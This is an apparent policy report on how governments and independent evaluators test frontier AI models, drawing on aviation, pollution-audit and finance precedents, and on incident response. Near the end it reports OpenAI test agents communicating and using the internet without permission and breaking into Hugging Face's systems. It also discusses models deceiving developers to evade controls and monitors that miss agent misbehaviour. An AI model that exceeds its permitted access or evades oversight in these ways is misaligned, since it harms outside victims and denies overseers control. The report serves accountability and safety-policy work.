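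The order bases its threshold on cyber ability alone. A model that is mediocre at hacking but good at helping people make biological weapons could fall outside it, although the federal testing office could still examine that model under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service also sees possible gaps if a major developer declines to take part or the review is too short to find the risks. It warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract hackers.

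Officials had until 1 August to design a framework with the detailed terms. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that they met the deadline after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the White House reviewed the framework on 4 August with a larger group of companies, who agreed to the arrangement.

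The White House decided not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the meetings and spoke to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes these terms:

- The framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. They must have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it defines neither condition clearly.
- During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment. Only some employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does.
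- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the results more accurate but leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find.

On 10 September the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact benchmark could train a model to score just below the threshold. But publishing the rules on confidentiality, staff access and trusted partners would not reveal any test questions. Three regulated parties could comment on drafts of those rules, which smaller competitors could not read.

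The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes a second opinion from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money because their outside work is limited. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The time needed for the extra assessment could be a serious problem within a 30-day limit unless the centres built their tests in advance.

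### What US testers may not do

Neither the agreements nor the order lets testers block a release. The order states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory system of licensing or advance approval. A developer can refuse access, or release its model before the testers finish.

However, the government has other powers that make such a refusal risky. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable ten days after Trump signed the order. On 26 June OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the framework is voluntary "in name only".

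The Center is a frequent critic of the administration, but the events support much of its argument. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a competitor. Two cases do not establish that every developer must now obtain approval, and there is little evidence that test results drove either decision. This lack of evidence is a problem because a company that fears an unexplained ban has less reason to show testers its most worrying results. The Center wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure and court review.

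The voluntary safety pact that six companies signed with the White House in September relies on internal controls and outside auditors. The companies have agreed to hire those auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### Britain's continuous access

UK AISI has no legal power over developers either, but it has benefited from long relationships with them. Anthropic gave both the British and US institutes access at several stages of development, and at critical times its engineers were in touch with them every day. Anthropic says this continuity uncovered more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation would have. Testers who have already attacked three versions of a safeguard know where to look in the fourth, and don't have to spend part of a 30-day test learning how the system works.

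Anthropic had a reason to praise a partnership that reflects well on it, but the weaknesses it admitted to make its account more credible. One drawback of close contact is that the developer learns which attacks the testers are trying. Transformer reports that UK AISI and its US counterpart have an agreement to share research and testing, so they can compare findings. This makes it harder for a developer to leave both institutes unaware of the same problem, provided they do not rely on the same documents and tools.

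### The European Commission's powers under Article 92

*Article 92* of the AI Act gives the European Commission a legal right to test general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of scientists. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also discuss the developer's own tests and safeguards before it asks for access to the model.

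The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. A separate law delayed some of the AI Act's other duties, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay does not directly affect this power. Detailed rules on evaluations followed on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

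The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), deal with several of the ways a developer can influence a test:

- The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it. Its access may match that of the developer's own employees.
- The developer must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation.
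- The Commission can require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do.
- When it appoints outside experts, the Commission must consider any ownership, staff or resources they share with a developer, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

The consequences are also stronger than in Britain or the United States. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the law.

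So far the Commission has mostly used milder tools. It prefers technical discussions with developers and uses its formal powers when those discussions are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. An Article 92 evaluation could follow if the answers are inadequate.

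The Commission may not yet be ready to use its full access. In September it was still building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

The Commission's power is weaker before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules while a developer is still testing a model, unless the model escapes and affects the EU market, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers models in testing at all. British and American testers, by contrast, regularly see unreleased models because developers let them. A government would do best to have both a legal right to demand access and a working relationship with developers that usually makes the demand unnecessary.

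### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the main precedent for a regulator relying on a manufacturer's own staff. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

US law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate much of the work of approving an aircraft. About 1,500 Boeing employees, whom Boeing paid, checked on the FAA's behalf whether the company's designs met the safety rules. An FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. The FAA had long delegated this kind of work because it could not employ specialists in every part of a modern aircraft. As the MAX project went on, the FAA passed more of the approvals to Boeing.

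The FAA lacked information it needed about MCAS. Boeing originally planned for the software to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights in 2016, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended the software to low-speed flight, but some of the FAA engineers responsible for safety did not hear about the change until after the first crash. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training airline pilots would need.

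A 2020 report by the House transportation committee described another warning that did not reach the FAA. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would react to a fault within about four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session a Boeing test pilot took more than ten and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents with delegated FAA duties reported undue pressure.

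Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but added these conditions:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can operate safety-critical controls without a command from the pilots, including how it might fail.
- The FAA must approve each employee who will act on its behalf, and must assign its own advisers to stay in contact with them.
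- Managers who interfere with those employees face penalties.
- The FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the approval of a new safety-critical feature.

In 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress found that, despite the law, Boeing employees with delegated duties could still face retaliation through their pay or layoff ranking.

The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, a much stronger power than American AI testers have, but it did not know it had a reason to. An AI testing office runs a similar risk if a developer gives a model new tools or more training after the test. The agreement should require the developer to report such changes at once and to let its engineers speak to officials without a manager present. Boeing's employees had a legal duty to the FAA, but a developer's engineers who help with a government test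 have no comparable duty unless a law or the agreement creates one.

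## Using third-party evaluators: who selects them, who pays and who sees the results

Even a third-party evaluator has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings if the developer chooses it, pays it and can replace it. The Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX for the FAA had much the same reason, because Boeing decided their pay.

The table compares five arrangements. The last row is based on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that would have the federal testing office license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check developers.

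| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who can dismiss | Who receives the full findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired by the developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, in talks with the evaluator | Developer | Developer |
| Embedded in the developer | Developer | Developer, or donors if the evaluator is a nonprofit | Both, by agreement | Developer | Developer; the public may see an edited report |
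| Contracted by government | Public body | Taxpayers | Public body | Public body, though the developer may be able to withdraw the model | Public body |
| Chosen by the regulator, paid by the firm | Regulator, or the firm with the regulator's approval | Firm | Regulator | Whoever made the appointment, but the firm still owes the regulator a report | Regulator and firm |
| Licensed as an IVO | Developer, from those with a licence | Developer | Law, and a plan that the licensing office approves | Developer can switch; the office can revoke the licence | Licensing office, and state attorneys general who opt in |

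A government contract gives the public body the most formal control, but the evaluator still needs access to the model. Adan and colleagues found that African evaluators who designed their own tests were at most partly independent if others controlled the computing, data and model access. A ministry that hires an evaluator but relies on the developer for access to the model is in the same position, unless a law guarantees that access.

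When the developer selects and pays the evaluator, the main danger is that it will shop around for a favourable result. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, warn that AI evaluation is developing in the same way.

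### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how to prevent this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and report them to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

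The economists worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked 233 plants at random for a reformed system and left the rest under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- Random assignment: the plants could no longer choose their auditors.
- Central payment: a common fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
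- Re-checks: technical staff from engineering colleges visited a random sample of plants soon after the auditors and repeated the measurements.
- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the re-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but re-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the reformed system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard.

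Emissions at plants in the reformed system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the reformed one. Their reporting changed with their incentives, so recruiting more honest auditors would not have been enough.

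The experiment has two limits as a guide for AI. The four changes came as a package, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. The regulator could also close a plant or have its power cut off, and truthful reports might have had much less effect if the regulator, like CAISSI, had been unable to act on them.

### Which parts would work for AI

An example shows why the reform worked. Suppose an evaluator finds a serious fault in a model. If it reports the fault, it has a 40% chance of losing future work worth $2 million, an expected cost of $800,000. If it leaves the fault out, it has a 5% chance of being found out and losing a licence worth $5 million, an expected cost of $250,000. The evaluator therefore has a financial incentive to stay silent.

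Random assignment and central payment would remove most of the $800,000 gain from silence. Re-checks that raised the chance of discovery to 20% would increase the expected cost of silence to $1 million. Either change would make honesty the better choice here, and having both would protect the public if one failed.

Central payment is the easiest part to copy, because it works even with a single developer. Re-checks could be more precise than in Gujarat, because a second team can rerun a test on a saved copy of the same model, whereas smoke changes from week to week. Judgements are harder to re-check. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant, but two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a developer's safety plan is adequate.

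That also makes it hard to pay evaluators for accuracy. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators by slipping simulated cases into their routine work without telling them which ones are simulated, as some forensic laboratories do. A fund could then pay a bonus for each planted fault an evaluator finds.

Random assignment is the hardest part to copy, because there are so few developers and evaluators. Suppose there are five developers and four qualified evaluators, and conflicts of interest rule out two evaluators for one developer. A draw every six months would give that developer the same evaluator as last time in half of cases, and both evaluators would know they would soon return. Each developer would also make up a fifth of the market, so an evaluator might go easy on one in the hope of selling it other services. Kalkar and colleagues would ban evaluators from selling advice or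 repairs to the companies they assess.

A small market also protects bad evaluators. If a country has only four, revoking one licence removes a quarter of its evaluation capacity, so a regulator may hesitate to do it. Accounting regulators have faced this problem since the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002, which left four firms auditing most of the world's large companies.

A government could make random assignment more useful by dividing each audit into parts and assigning each part separately. If each of the five developers has two audits a year and each audit has eight parts, such as cyberattack, biology and internal monitoring, there are 80 assignments a year. Each evaluator would do about 20, enough for officials to notice if one consistently found fewer problems than the others. One evaluator would still have to lead each audit and look for dangers that no single part covers.

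### Skilled-person reviews in British finance

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) uses a method that does not need a large market. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it can order a financial firm to be reviewed by an independent expert, called a skilled person. The FCA decides what the review must cover. It either appoints the expert itself or lets the firm appoint one it approves, and the firm pays in both cases.

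The FCA orders these reviews when it has a particular concern, so it can choose a reviewer with the right skills rather than pick one at random. An AI regulator could do the same. If a developer reported that its model could not help anyone make a virus, and government testers doubted it, the regulator could order a review by a virologist at the developer's expense. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar review of contested findings by a panel of evaluators who took no part in the original work. They note that a law would first have to define when a regulator may order such a review.

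Who selects the reviewer and who may read the review are separate decisions. In January 2014 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) appointed the consultancy Promontory to examine how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated small businesses in financial trouble. Promontory finished in September 2016, but the FCA published only summaries, in late 2017. The full report became public in February 2018, four years after Promontory's appointment, when a parliamentary committee published it following a leak.

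The method also depends on legal power. The FCA can punish a firm that refuses a review, while a US developer is currently free to decline.

### Evaluators inside the developer

Developers have offered a different arrangement, the embedded assessment, which gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can reveal risks that tests of a finished model miss. For example, evaluators can check whether anyone would notice if the developer's own AI agents misbehaved.

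The early trials were small. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating its models' attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

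In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators. Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because bank supervisors have legal authority and the bank cannot remove them. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees.

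Charnock and colleagues would reduce the developer's control through terms agreed in advance. The main ones are:

- Evaluators see whatever employees doing similar work can see, and the developer must give a reason for any refusal.
- They stay continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter.
- The developer can remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators state whether the removals affected their conclusions.
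- Serious unresolved concerns go to the developer's board or a similar body, and later, as the practice matures, to government.

A government has good reason to want the last of these routes open from the start, because the board may be part of the problem. It could also borrow a rule from finance, where companies listed in the United States must disclose a change of auditor within four business days and describe any recent disagreements. If developers had to tell the government when they ended an embedded assessment, and the evaluators were free to explain what had happened, dismissing the evaluators would at least attract attention.

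Kalkar and colleagues have a different worry, that evaluators who work inside a developer will come to ask the developer's questions and neglect those of hospitals and schools that use its models. This is a reason to keep other kinds of evaluation going, but not a strong reason to refuse inside access, because nobody can check the developer's internal systems from outside.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

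METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an outsider can achieve on the developer's terms. One of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have removed any part of the review or vetoed all of it, but it removed nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes.

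METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic left some examples out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

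It helped readers to know which way the hidden evidence pointed, but they could not judge it for themselves. The veto creates another problem, even if Anthropic never uses it. If a developer blocked the three harshest of ten reviews, the other seven could all be accurate and still make its record look better than it is.

The terms had improved by November. Anthropic shared much more private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose the removal and say whether the conclusions depended on the removed information. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

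METR published a longer study alongside the review, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and this time the removals mattered. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as stating that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were missing. The missing findings included an analysis of what might slow the research down.

METR has criticized Anthropic's work despite its own ties to the industry. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered an earlier risk report from February, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. Anthropic continued to work with METR afterward. This reflects well on both, but a government can't build a system that relies on the good conduct of one evaluator and one developer. Where trade secrets really prevent publication,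 officials with the right clearance should receive the full version.

### Licensing in the federal draft

The federal draft would require outside checks of developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. Starting a year after the law passed, each developer would have to hire a licensed IVO every six months to check whether it was following the law and its own safety framework, and whether it was controlling catastrophic risks. These are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage.

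To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan of its tests and methods to CAISSI's director. The developer would have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO would send its report to the director, who could order extra audits to reproduce its findings. If it found that a developer's violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have seven days to refer the matter to the US attorney general. A developer that denied access could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

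This gives the government far more information than a voluntary arrangement, but four features weaken it.

The developer would still choose its IVO, and the U.S. House of Representatives draft has no rule against switching to a more lenient one after a bad report. This is close to the old system in Gujarat, except that the IVOs would be licensed.

IVOs would also make a political judgement, because the draft defines a level of risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Zelikow and colleagues would leave that judgement to elected government.

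An IVO might also hesitate to correct its own mistakes. It would have seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, but the director would have to revoke its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. The draft would work better if it treated an IVO that promptly reported its error differently from one that waited for somebody else to find it.

The public would see little, because the reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests and the draft does not require the IVO to publish its own version. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The scheme would expire after three years, which leaves about two years of audits.

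A separate bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, has been before Congress since July and would also require checks every six months by licensed IVOs.

### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's IVO bill, SB 813, into law on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must, by 1 January 2028, set the criteria for becoming an IVO and the procedures for suspending one. Developers do not have to use an IVO.

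An IVO may charge market rates to the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This condition removes the most direct pressure but not the hope of being hired again, which gave Gujarat's auditors a reason to please their clients.

Legislators narrowed SB 813 before passing it. Earlier versions, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. A later version would have created a state commission on AI standards. Legislators dropped both ideas. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit as evidence, but the audit does not decide the case. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the removal of the commission but still called a state framework for independent verification organizations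 (IVOs) premature.

Removing the presumption probably made the law safer, because a developer that could get protection from lawsuits by paying a certifier would have had a strong reason to choose the most lenient one. But few developers may seek certification when the law neither requires it nor offers much reward for it.

A companion law, AB 1405, is stricter. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 2029 anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months. On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to meet some of the deadlines about a year early and raised the possibility of placing IVOs inside the leading developers.

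Illinois has gone further than California by making annual audits compulsory for large developers under its SB 315. Kalkar and colleagues put the first audits in 2028, a year after the law takes effect. Auditors must be competent and financially independent, but the law names no body to decide who qualifies.

### A fund between the developer and the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues' paper, from November 2026, is the most detailed attempt to fix the problem of who chooses and pays. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they could benefit from a larger market. Under their plan, developers would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, on a sliding scale. A fund administrator, whom neither developers nor IVOs help to govern, would choose the evaluator and pay it. An evaluation would go through these steps:

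1. IVOs bid for the work by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need.
2. An independent committee rejects bids that are not good enough, and only then compares prices. If several IVOs qualify, it rotates the work or holds a competition.
3. The developer can object to an IVO that has a conflict of interest or lacks a skill, but cannot pick a replacement.
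4. If the developer refuses to hand over information, an arbitrator decides.
5. The fund pays the IVO for completing each stage of the plan, whatever it finds.
6. The developer and the body that licenses IVOs receive the full report. The public receives a statement of the overall result, what the IVO tested and what it could not test.

The plan resembles the Gujarat reform, with two sensible changes for a small market. A committee matches evaluators to the work instead of assigning them by lot, and part of the fund pays for training and for helping new evaluators enter the market. The plan also reserves money for repeat tests that neither the developer nor the original evaluator can block.

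Another good feature is that an IVO could report having too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Otherwise a developer might pass by withholding evidence that would make it fail. Kalkar and colleagues give an example from Michigan, where the auditor general wanted data about the software that handles unemployment benefits. The unemployment agency relied on an outside company for the data and failed to supply complete figures on time, which delayed the audits.

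The main drawback is complexity. The plan needs a licensing body, a fund administrator, an arbitrator, a body to certify individual evaluators and institutions to check the test methods, and most of these do not exist. That is a lot of administration for five developers. Kalkar and colleagues have a larger market in mind, because they also want IVOs to examine AI in schools, hiring and other everyday uses. A government starting with a few developers could let an existing regulator choose evaluators and charge developers for them, as the FCA does, and add the other bodies if the market grows.

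### Judging the judges

All of these schemes rely on someone to decide which evaluators are good enough. Europe's system for medical devices shows what can go wrong when that supervision is weak. Under the rules then in force, breast implant manufacturers each chose and paid a private certifier authorised by a national government. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing firm.

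From about 2001 PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so PIP's staff had time to hide the evidence. The certifier did not inspect the company's business records or test the implants. In March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, inspectors from the French medical regulator visited the factory and found the fraud. By then at least 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

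In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act if they saw signs of a problem. TÜV Rheinland argued that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it. Its claim to have followed the rules had some merit, which reflects badly on the rules and on the governments that accepted them. French courts nevertheless held TÜV Rheinland liable to some of the women. The federal draft would bar most such lawsuits against an IVO.

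Public inspectors took about nine years to find the fraud, so public expertise does not guarantee quick detection. But they had the authority to enter the factory and did not depend on PIP for business. The EU has since required certifiers to make unannounced visits and test samples. Experts from the European Commission and other member states now also take part when a country assesses one of its certifiers.

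An AI developer could deceive an evaluator more easily than PIP did, by supplying a different model from the one it uses. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lowest level, which is the highest that current practice reaches, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the top level, the auditor can rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice. A licensing office should require every report to state its level, so that a minister can tell whether the auditor checked the model or only documents.

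Like any buyer of tests, the office also needs people who have run tests themselves. Without them, it could not judge whether an applicant's test is long enough, for example whether an agent should have two days to attack a mock hospital instead of the two hours planned. The office could ask other evaluators, but they may be the applicant's competitors.

The work would take about two full-time employees, or roughly $700,000 a year at the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 each. This assumes five developers, each audited twice a year, which makes ten reports. If two officials spent two weeks on each report, that would take 40 person-weeks. If three officials also spent six weeks on each of three audits, repeating parts of them, that would add 54. But no two people know enough about biology, cyberattacks and AI training to do it all, so the office would have to borrow specialists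 from a larger testing team.

Under the federal draft, CAISSI would both license IVOs and do its own evaluations. This conflicts with one of Kalkar and colleagues' rules. They want the licensing body to do no evaluations, because it could favour its own methods or treat IVOs as rivals. That risk is real but smaller than the risk of a licensing body whose staff have never run a test. CAISSI could keep licensing decisions in a separate team and lend that team testers for particular cases.

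Brundage and colleagues suggest another solution, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the nonprofit board that oversees company auditors in the United States. It could pay more than the civil service and withdraw an auditor's accreditation, while government would have final approval of its standards. The higher pay would make specialists easier to hire, but the officials who approved the standards would still have to understand them.

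## Responding when the developer's own system is involved

Officials who doubt a test result can usually repeat the test. In an incident they may have only hours, because an agent inside a hospital's network can copy more records while they decide. If the agent belongs to a developer, that company usually holds the logs of what the agent did and the controls that can stop it. Officials then depend on the company for evidence that could help the hospital sue it.

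Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes two other problems they discussed. An agent can use several connected services at once, so isolating one machine may not stop it. AI systems can also behave differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. An evaluator can rerun a poorly recorded test, but an investigator may have only the original logs.

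### Who does what in each phase

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA contains ten voluntary practices. It recommends that developers do most of the work and notify the government, but it gives officials no power to direct them.

The developer's tasks in the table come from the guidance, as The National Law Review describes it. The guidance also calls for outside auditors. Most other entries, including all of the last column, are recommendations based on the functions a public body should retain.

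| Phase | Developer | Government | Outside investigator | What the developer should not decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Limits agents' access, assesses risks and runs drills | Names a duty official and joins drills | Audits the controls and monitoring | Which events require a call to the government |
| Detect | Monitors its agents and tests the monitors | Matches victims' reports to possible sources | Looks for gaps in the monitoring | Whether to dismiss an alert that may involve outsiders |
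| Respond | Stops the agents and preserves evidence | Declares any public emergency and orders a shutdown where the law allows | Takes a copy of the logs and reconstructs events | Whether to keep similar agents running, and what evidence to discard |
| Recover | Rebuilds its systems and tests the new controls | Reviews the case for restarting | Checks that the new controls would have worked | When to restart, if outsiders were at risk |
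| Report | Notifies victims and files reports | Confirms that victims know and warns the public | Publishes its own findings | Which victims to tell, and the official account of the cause |

Under the first phase of the guidance, senior leaders should approve the risk before a training run or evaluation starts, and one risk assessment can cover several runs. Officials could not approve every run, and few developers would let them, but the two sides can agree in advance on which events require a call. For example, a developer could promise to call the duty official within an hour of any sign that an agent had reached an outside system. Without that agreement, an engineer who sees a strange alert at night has to decide whether it is serious enough to involve the government.

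The guidance covers both control incidents and near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Developers should watch for both, but victims may notice an intrusion first and not know which company's agent caused it. A national cyber agency could take victims' reports and ask every developer to search its logs for the reported addresses and times.

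During the response phase, a developer should be free to stop its own agents immediately, without asking anyone. The guidance supports this by calling for automatic shutdown of the affected agents and a pause for similar ones. But once there are signs that an agent has entered someone else's system, the developer should not decide alone to keep similar agents running, because outsiders would bear much of the risk.

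Evidence needs the same protection. The guidance tells developers to preserve models, logs and records of blocked actions to the extent that an investigation needs them, but a company that may face a lawsuit has a reason to take a narrow view of what investigators need. On the first day, officials should send a written request to preserve everything and have an outside investigator take a copy. The guidance also asks developers to have people verify the key facts and to cross-check those facts with models from a different family.

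The developer's lawyers can also restrict what others learn. The National Law Review notes that the guidance does not address legal privilege, which lets a company keep certain legal communications and documents confidential. The same article advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. In the United States, privilege generally does not protect the underlying facts, and it does not always protect the investigation report. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. Officials should therefore ask for logs and a timeline immediately instead of waiting for a report they may never receive.

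Before restarting, a developer should replay the incident to check that its new controls would have caught it. It should also record what risk remains and who accepted it. If the incident happened during training, the repair must not teach the model to repeat the behaviour or to hide it better.

A developer may still restart too early. Suppose one more day of checks would cost it $2 million and remove a 5% chance of a second incident that would do $100 million of damage to others. The checks would prevent $5 million of expected damage. If the developer expects to pay only a fifth of any damage, the checks are worth only $1 million to it, less than they cost, so it restarts. US agencies have no general power to forbid this, but a developer could agree to wait until an outside investigator has confirmed the repair.

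Under the reporting practices, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not its final target, and give the victims' own responders timelines and transcripts. Developers' voluntary reports to CAISSI and the NSA can also cover near-misses. The Vanguard USA adds that developers should inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. It also notes that a Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

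State laws require reports of some incidents, but their definitions can leave out serious ones. California's SB 53 covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to produce such behaviour. An agent could break into a company and steal its data without clearly meeting either definition.

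### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, before the agencies issued their guidance, models OpenAI was testing entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report give most of the dates.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents communicating and using the internet without permission |
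| 27 June | After an alert, on-call staff advise that OpenAI does not need to stop the test run |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 11–13 July | The models compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes news of the attack without knowing who caused it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its models to the attack, and it tells Hugging Face |
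| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

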